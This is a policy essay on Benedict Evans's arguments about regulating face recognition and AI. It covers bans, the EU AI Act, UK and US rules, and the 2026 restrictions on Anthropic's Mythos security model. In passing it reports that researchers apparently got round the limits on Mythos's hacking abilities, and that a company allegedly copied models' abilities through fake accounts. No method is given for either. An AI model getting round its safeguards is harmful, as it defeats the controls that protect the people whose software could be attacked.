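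The method is weaker where people have no settled norm or disagree about it. Nissenbaum (2019) admits in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain* that bare GPS coordinates can fall outside the theory because they seem to have no meaning. The same could be true of the list of numbers that represents an anonymous shopper's face. Existing norms may also be bad. In later work, Nissenbaum answers that a new practice can be justified if it serves the purpose of the setting better, but to apply that test to policing, people have to argue about what policing is for.

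Evans is right that no method will produce one answer for every country, but he is wrong if he means that argument can't show that some answers are better than others. The court opinions and Nissenbaum's theory both explain why checking everyone differs from looking for a suspect, but neither can be used to determine how much safety would justify checking everyone.

### Should face recognition be banned?

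Some critics think it is a mistake to sort uses into good and bad ones. In 2018 the law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger called for a total ban on face recognition before the systems became "too entrenched in our lives". They argued that people can't easily hide or change their faces, governments already hold named photos of most adults, and cameras are cheap and everywhere, so a state needs little more than software to identify everyone in public.

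Stark (2019), in *Facial Recognition is the Plutonium of AI*, thinks face recognition is harmful regardless of how people use it or how accurate it is. He argues that attaching numbers to faces makes it possible to sort people by race, and would push even a society without racism towards becoming racist. He would ban the technology for almost all purposes, with tightly controlled exceptions such as an aid for people with impaired sight.

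Stark's argument is hard to apply to passport control, where the machine compares two pictures of one traveller and nobody has to sort anyone by race. He says of similar uses that other ways of confirming identity work just as well, so the risk isn't worth taking. But that is a judgement about the risks and benefits of a particular use, and it could be different for a border than for a shop. Hartzog and Selinger have a stronger case, though it is mainly against identifying strangers. A phone that checks only its owner's face adds little to the danger they describe, unless, as Stark fears, it gets people used to the technology.

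Schneier and Penney (2026), in *AI Surveillance Is Being Supercharged*, give a reason to object to surveillance even if the police catch only people who have broken the law. Same-sex relationships and recreational marijuana were both illegal before many people came to accept them. Opinion changed, they argue, because some people lived differently anyway and showed others that morality could change. Constant surveillance would discourage such people. The essay doesn't measure the size of this effect, and people campaigned for gay rights under heavy policing, so its warning that progress becomes "impossible" is too strong. But it does describe a harm that Evans's questions don't cover, because the harm falls on society rather than on the person in front of the camera.

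Schneier and Penney would combine bans with privacy laws and other measures. Schneier had argued in *Banning Facial Recognition Isn't Enough* (2020) that banning one way of identifying people leaves the rest of the surveillance system in place. Under a face recognition ban, for example, a developer could switch to identifying people by gait.

Supporters of police use first cite the arrests it leads to. The Home Office's *Consultation on a new legal framework* (2025) credits the technology with 962 arrests by the Metropolitan Police in a year, for offences including rape. Gikay (2026), in *Response to the UK Government's Consultation on New Legal Framework*, argues for rules that are proportionate and depend on the context. Parliament would set the main safeguards, and secondary legislation would add the details.

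The arrest figure shows that the system finds wanted people, but not how many of them the police would have found without it. A fair test would compare similar areas with and without the cameras. Opponents also doubt that safeguards will work. Statewatch's *Submission to Home Office consultation on a new legal framework* calls on the Home Office to halt its rollout until police forces have passed proper privacy audits.

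### What governments have decided

San Francisco banned its police and other agencies from using face recognition four months before Evans's September essay. It was the first US city to do so, according to The Ploughshares Monitor's *The "plutonium of AI"* (2019). Oakland and two Massachusetts towns soon followed. But bans can be loosened as easily as safeguards. Biometric Update's *The tide on face biometric bans is turning and keeps turning* reports that by 2022 New Orleans was considering a weaker law and Virginia's legislators wanted to replace their year-old ban on police use.

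Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has prohibited the police from using live face recognition in public places. It makes exceptions for finding missing people and victims of certain crimes, preventing an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, and locating suspects in listed serious crimes. A member state has to pass its own law to use the exceptions, and a court or independent authority must normally approve each use in advance. The Act is less strict about searching recorded footage, and Evans also distinguishes between live and recorded footage. Statewatch calls the Act's safeguards "at best vague and at worst circumventable".

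In Britain, the Metropolitan Police tried live face recognition at the Notting Hill Carnival in 2016, without any specific law governing its use. In 2020 the Court of Appeal ruled against South Wales Police because its rules left officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where. But the court accepted that police could rely on common law powers and what the Home Office's *Options assessment* describes as a patchwork of other rules. The government opened a consultation on a dedicated law in December 2025. While the consultation was still open, ministers were planning a national rollout with 40 new vans, according to Liberty's *Facial recognition consultation* (2026).

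The government promised to respond within 12 weeks of the consultation's close in February 2026, but didn't do so until 4 November. The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) announced new safeguards and an independent watchdog. EconoTimes' *UK Commissioner Backs Facial Recognition Rules, Seeks Oversight Details* (2026) explains that the Police Reform Bill would cover law enforcement and some safeguarding uses in England and Wales, with a separate code for businesses. Page (2026) had argued in *Two cameras, two rules* that the law should also cover shops, because they too scan people in public places. Which British rules apply may therefore depend on Evans's first question, whether the state or a company is using face recognition, even when the cameras do the same thing.

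In the United States, immigration agents scan people's faces in the street with a phone app called Mobile Fortify. *"ICE Out of Our Faces Act" would ban ICE and CBP use* (Brodkin, 2026) describes a bill from a few Senate Democrats that would ban the two main immigration agencies from using face recognition and make them delete the data they had collected. Members of Congress were still proposing new limits in September 2026, according to EPIC's *Face Surveillance & Biometrics*.

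Companies may give individuals the same ability. The New York Times reported in February 2026 that Meta planned to add face recognition to its smart glasses so that wearers could identify people they looked at. Evans's choice between state and company doesn't quite fit this case, because a private individual would be using the technology. The wearer would benefit, possibly without the other person knowing they had been identified.

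San Francisco and the European Union debated their rules before most of the uses they restrict had become routine, but British police and American immigration agents used the technology first, and legislators are now deciding what limits to impose. The order matters for Evans's four ways of settling because he writes as if people *decide* that they don't care about a new practice, when they may simply get used to it. Alito made the same point about tracking in *Jones*, writing that people who dislike losing privacy may eventually accept the loss as inevitable. If the cameras come first, a lack of protest years later is poor evidence that the public would have agreed to them.

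## Who should make the rules, and about what?

By September 2019, technology companies were setting up ethics boards in response to worries about face recognition, and people in the industry were writing codes of conduct for engineers to sign. Evans calls these measures "necessary" but insufficient. He writes that they amount to promising not to build systems that give wrong results or systems that do bad things.

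Evans compares a company's promises about its own AI to promising yourself not to screw up. Nobody plans a mistake, and one company's promise doesn't stop other companies from making it. A fault in the car rental firm Hertz's software, which used forty-year-old technology, had recently led police to arrest customers for stealing cars they had rented. One driver was luckier, because the officer who stopped him knew that a database could be wrong and had the authority to check. Evans thinks teaching police officers, lawyers and judges to expect errors is probably more useful than collecting promises from engineers.

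The second promise depends on people agreeing about what is bad. Megvii, one of China's larger face recognition companies, had an ethics board too, and Evans says the board approved its city surveillance products. In its 2019 share prospectus, Megvii claimed 106 Chinese cities as customers. The company mentioned law enforcement, but also uses few people would mind, such as helping police identify an elderly person who had forgotten their name.

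Evans adds that face recognition was becoming a commodity, so if one company refused to build a product, any other software company could build it.

This fits the largest AI models less well. In his newsletter of 1 March 2026, Evans (2026) wrote that only a handful of companies could build what the US military wanted. One of them, Anthropic, had a contract that ruled out domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, threatened to force the company to remove those limits, and OpenAI said it was willing to provide what the Pentagon wanted. So one company's refusal didn't keep the technology from the Pentagon, even with very few suppliers. Evans also asked why unelected chief executives should decide what an army can do, but he didn't say who should.

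On 12 September 2026, the heads of three of the largest AI firms seemed to make a bigger promise, agreeing that it was time to slow development at the frontier. Palfrey (2026), in *Holding up more voices in this big week*, welcomed this but doubted that anything would change, given the companies' record of charging ahead. Evans's 2019 objection also applies, because companies outside the agreement need not slow down. In July, Evans (2026) had written that no AI lab had a lasting lead and that it was unclear what, apart from cost, kept competitors out.

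### Why nobody regulated Excel

Governments can compel companies that haven't promised anything. Evans accepts that they can require audits, punish mistakes, give people a right to delete their data, and ban particular uses. The difficulty is choosing the right "level of abstraction", his term for how broadly a rule should apply. After Bernie Madoff's investment fraud collapsed, nobody called for tighter regulation of Excel. The right target was financial services, which itself has separate rules for mortgages, credit cards and the stock market. Evans thinks a single law covering phone unlocking, the recognition of loyalty-card holders in supermarkets, and police cameras is unlikely to work well.

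Evans has repeated this argument for years with new examples. In *Regulating technology* (2020), he applied it to cars. A government can tell Ford to reduce emissions, but not to fix parking or build bike lanes, because those are other people's jobs. Evans (2026) applied it to a proposed British ban on social media for under-16s. He asked whether the worry was content, recommendation systems or messaging, since a ban aimed at messaging might have to include text messages.

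The fullest version of this argument is in Evans's 2024 essay *The problem of AI ethics*, which describes the British Post Office scandal. A computer system built by Fujitsu showed cash shortfalls that didn't exist, and the Post Office prosecuted its branch managers for theft. Courts convicted close to a thousand of them over 15 years, and at least four people killed themselves. Some staff at both organisations knew about the bugs, but witnesses told the courts that the system worked. Evans writes that nobody concluded Britain needed a "SQL Regulator" (SQL is a language for querying databases). He blames the Post Office and Fujitsu, as well as courts that failed to test the evidence.

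François Chollet, an AI researcher, had made the same comparison in 2023, in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes on his blog. Chollet thought harmful applications and monopolies might need regulation. He thought the technology itself didn't need it any more than databases or transistors did.

The Post Office case supports Evans less than it seems to, because one of the rules that failed was about computers in general. Prosecutors in England and Wales once had to show that a computer had been working properly before they could use its records as evidence. Parliament repealed that requirement in 1999, and courts then presumed that a computer was working unless someone produced evidence that it wasn't. A branch manager who couldn't inspect Fujitsu's software had little hope of producing any. A better rule on computer evidence would have protected these defendants, and it would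 also protect people arrested over a false face recognition match. Such a rule would apply to far more than post offices without requiring a regulator for SQL.

### Does a law about AI make sense?

Evans argues that AI causes different harms in different places, and that understanding those harms takes different kinds of expertise. He concludes that "AI" is the wrong subject for a law.

The first premise is hard to dispute. Evans contrasts a search engine that explains how to kill yourself with a model that looks for multiple sclerosis drugs. Arguments about content moderation apply to the search engine but don't help decide how to test the drug model. But different harms can have a common cause. Evans's examples of skewed data involve both skin and gas turbines, and a duty to record where training data came from would help investigators in either case.

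The second premise is only partly true. In late 2020, Evans asked in *The regulator's puzzle* whether a financial regulator worried about AI bias in mortgages should build its own expertise or turn to a central "digital" body, but he didn't answer. Knowing what counts as unfair lending takes financial expertise, but measuring a model's errors takes much the same skill in any industry. NIST's tests of 189 face recognition algorithms are useful to police forces, airports and banks, few of which could have run them. A country could leave the rules to each industry's regulator and still pay for one good testing laboratory.

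Even if both premises were completely true, they would show only that one law can't deal with everything. A broad law might still deal with some of it. Evans himself says in *Regulating technology* that every company has to follow employment, accounting and criminal law, and that some industries also have their own laws. European data protection law works the same way. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets common rules for personal data in shops, banks and hospitals, which also have rules of their own. It leaves out purely personal activities, and a separate directive covers the police. So the EU treated some of the cases on Evans's 2019 list separately without needing a new law for every use.

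Evans's better argument against broad laws is that legislators often write them badly. *When tech says 'no'* (2023) explains that an industry may object to a rule because it simply finds the rule annoying, because it foresees damage that legislators have missed, or because it can't comply. Legislators tend to assume that the industry is only annoyed. California ignored warnings about a 2019 law meant to make Uber drivers employees, and the law applied to freelancers in general. Evans says the state exempted over 100 professions and then had to abandon the law, but in fact California amended it and kept it. His example of an impossible demand is encryption that the police can break but foreign spies can't.

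The same test applies to AI rules. Companies can publish error rates for different groups, though they may find it annoying, but they can't promise that a face recognition system will never be wrong, because it gives only a similarity score.

Broad rules also cost small companies more in proportion to their size. Evans calls regulation a "regressive tax" that favours established firms, and he supports this with figures on compliance costs at American banks.

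### Rules for the car and rules for the driver

Evans often points out that no single law covers car safety, congestion charges, drunk teenagers and the oil supply. But some of the rules he mentions apply to the car itself, whatever the driver uses it for. He writes that seat belts took 75 years to become compulsory, and concedes that governments didn't rely on competition to make cars safer. In 2020 he wrote that governments set speed limits but don't build them into cars. Since July 2024, the EU has required every new car to have a system that detects the limit and warns the driver, who can override it.

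A seat belt rule makes sense for all cars because a crash throws people forward whatever the purpose of the trip, and because the manufacturer can fit a belt far more cheaply than each driver can. This suggests that a rule should apply to an AI model, rather than to its uses, when the model poses the same danger across different uses and its maker is best placed to reduce it.

The EU's AI Act came to include rules about both the uses of AI and the models themselves. The European Commission's 2021 proposal was mostly about uses, much as Evans recommends. It would have banned a few, set strict conditions for others, such as hiring and credit scoring, and left most alone. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while legislators were still negotiating, and the final law of 2024 added duties for companies that make general-purpose models, which people can use in many ways the maker didn't choose.

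The reasoning is similar to that for seat belts. A hospital and a bank may build products on the same model, and neither can inspect its training data or retrain it. The Act therefore requires the model's maker to give such customers technical documentation. For models that pose "systemic risk", the maker must also test for dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

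Chollet called limits on the size of models pointless. The EU's computing threshold triggers duties rather than capping models, but it shares a weakness with a cap, because computing power is a poor measure of what a model can do. A developer can get a capable model with less computing by copying an existing one. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of using 29 million fake accounts to copy its models' abilities.

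In July 2025, Evans (2025) wrote that the AI Act had much the same premises and consequences as President Biden's AI policy. He described that policy as an attempt to control "vague and speculative" harms, made by people who thought Washington had failed to act on social media. He also thought it was hostile to open source and would hand AI over to the big technology companies. These criticisms are unfair to the Act as a whole. Most of it concerns named uses, it excuses many open-source models from the documentation duties, and few start-ups can afford to train a model with 10²⁵ operations, the threshold for its systemic-risk rules. Evans has a stronger case against those rules, since legislators wrote them for harms that mostly hadn't happened yet.

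Evans's views on AI policy are also close to those of Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI. In February 2026, responding to a Bloomberg report on the firm's influence over the Trump administration's technology policy, he said he "mostly" agreed with its two founders on AI and crypto and wouldn't comment further. He had left the firm more than six years earlier and was already making the same argument before he left, so this agreement is no reason to reject his argument. But it does help explain why he worries more about the harm rules could do than about the harm of having none.

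### A danger in the model itself

The hardest case for Evans came in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that is very good at finding security flaws in software. It can combine several weak points in different parts of a system to break in. Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in the operating system OpenBSD that would let anyone crash it. Anthropic kept the model from the public and gave it to other large technology companies so they could repair their systems first. Evans (2026) thought the company had a record of questionable apocalyptic statements, but noted that security experts found this one much more credible.

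It is hard to find the right industry to regulate here, because banks, hospitals and carmakers all run flawed software, and the same ability helps a defender fix a flaw or an attacker exploit it. Evans's usual approach would be to punish the harmful use, and breaking into computers is already a crime. But punishment works only if the police can reach the attacker. In June, Evans described a cyber attack that had stopped production at Jaguar Land Rover for five weeks and that investigators blamed on Russia. He asked what would happen if "you didn't need to be a country to do this".

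That month the US government restricted the models themselves. *The Mythos Recall and the Global AI Sovereignty Debate* (Hendrix, 2026) reported that on 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic by letter to suspend foreign nationals' access to its new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Evans (2026), researchers at Amazon had apparently got round the limits on Mythos's hacking abilities. The order also covered foreigners working in the United States, including some of Anthropic's founders. The company took both models down until it could check users' identities.

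Evans first compared the order to older American bans on exporting a PowerMac computer and web browsers with strong encryption, which he said had not lasted. Two weeks later the government let about 100 named American companies and agencies use the models, and OpenAI's new models came under the same restrictions. Evans (2026) called this "a mess", with unqualified officials banning and unbanning products without process or transparency. But he also wrote that serious people took the threat very seriously, and that "doing something is reasonable".

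Evans laughed at Anthropic for asking for restrictions and then complaining when they came. Gyges (2026), in *Did Anthropic Ask For This?*, made the same charge and quoted a proposal that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had published days earlier. Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model that posed unacceptable risks, but only for four specified kinds of risk and in light of a third-party assessment. By Evans's own description, the June order had no such process, so a company could consistently ask for what Amodei proposed and object to the order.

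The Commerce Department lifted the order on 30 June, less than three weeks after issuing it. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile. Kahn's *Anthropic’s Fable model is back* (Fortune, 2026) called American AI policy a "mess", a word Evans also used.

Evans doubted that such restrictions could work for long. He thought Chinese labs were at most a year behind, and China already had a black market in access to Western models. But a delay of some months could still help if people used it to repair software. By that standard, Anthropic's decision in April was better designed than the government's order, because Anthropic gave defenders the model first. The order shut out every foreign defender, even though American companies also run software that foreigners maintain.

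### An exception or a change of mind?

Evans hasn't said that he has changed his mind, and most of what he wrote in June and July is consistent with his earlier work. On 5 July, Evans (2026) called the security issues "real" and complained that the restrictions had involved no due process or "repeatability". He had asked for a repeatable chain of logic about police cameras in 2019, and for repeatable rules about Chinese apps in 2020. In the July newsletter, he also asked whether regulators should intervene early and guess, or wait until it is too late. He had raised the same question in *The regulator's puzzle*, about a European case against Google that took seven years.

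When he says that doing something is reasonable, however, he accepts, at least in principle, a limit on who can have a model, whatever they want it for. That is a rule about a technology, so by his earlier reasoning it is like having a regulator for SQL. He seems to treat it as an exception for a serious threat, and he made the remark in a short newsletter item, so it shouldn't be read as a new theory. But his reason for the exception would apply to any model that could do great damage in the hands of someone the law can't reach.

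The number of such models will depend on how far the technology goes, and Evans's view of that has changed. In 2019 he compared machine learning to databases and washing machines, and wrote that dogs were much more intelligent than any of it. By 2024 he wrote that nobody in technology knew what generative AI would look like at the end of the year. On 14 June 2026 he explained why this was unlike earlier changes. In the mid-1990s nobody knew which internet companies would win, but everybody knew that PCs were expensive and that telephone companies couldn't give every home fibre broadband within a year. There is no good theory of why large language models work so well, so nobody knows how much better they can get.

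In 2024 Evans concluded that legislators should be humble, because writing laws about AI then was like writing laws about aeroplanes in 1910. That is a good reason to avoid detailed rules that will soon be out of date, but also to doubt that regulating uses will be enough, since a government can't write rules for uses nobody has thought of. It can require companies to test new models before release without correctly predicting how they will be used, although the testers still have to decide which dangers to look for.

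### Whose rules will spread?

At the end of the 2019 essay, Evans wrote that Americans tended to discuss face recognition in terms of their constitution, but nobody elsewhere cared what was in it. Megvii, he noted, was already selling its city systems in 15 countries outside China. He thought the interesting question was how far the EU's and China's models of regulation would each spread.

GDPR gave the EU's model an early advantage. A company with European users has to follow European rules wherever its servers are, and Evans observed in 2020 that for practical reasons it would probably follow them for all its users. But companies can also withhold products from Europe. In June 2026 Apple said it wouldn't offer its new AI assistant in the EU because competition law would require it to give rival assistants the same access to the phone. According to Apple, officials refused to say in advance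 whether a compromise that needed 18 months of work would be legal. Evans had heard similar stories from other large technology companies and found it hard to see this as regulation in good faith, though all of these accounts come from companies that the law restricts.

Evans hadn't expected in 2019 that countries might lose access to the technology altogether. The American order cut off Anthropic's foreign customers without notice, and in July he cited a Reuters report that China was considering export controls on its open-source models. A government that relies on foreign models can regulate how people use them but has little say over how they are built or whether they stay available.

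Britain is in roughly that position. In September 2026 its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said the country had in effect already banned superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. He argued that Britain lacks the energy and data centres to build it, and that copyright law makes it illegal to develop a leading language model there (Breese, 2026, *UK Wants to Lead the World on AI Safety*). He therefore saw no need for "a bill for the sake of doing a bill". Evans's own test counts against this argument, because copyright law exists to protect authors and publishers and does not stop someone in Britain from using a dangerous model trained abroad.
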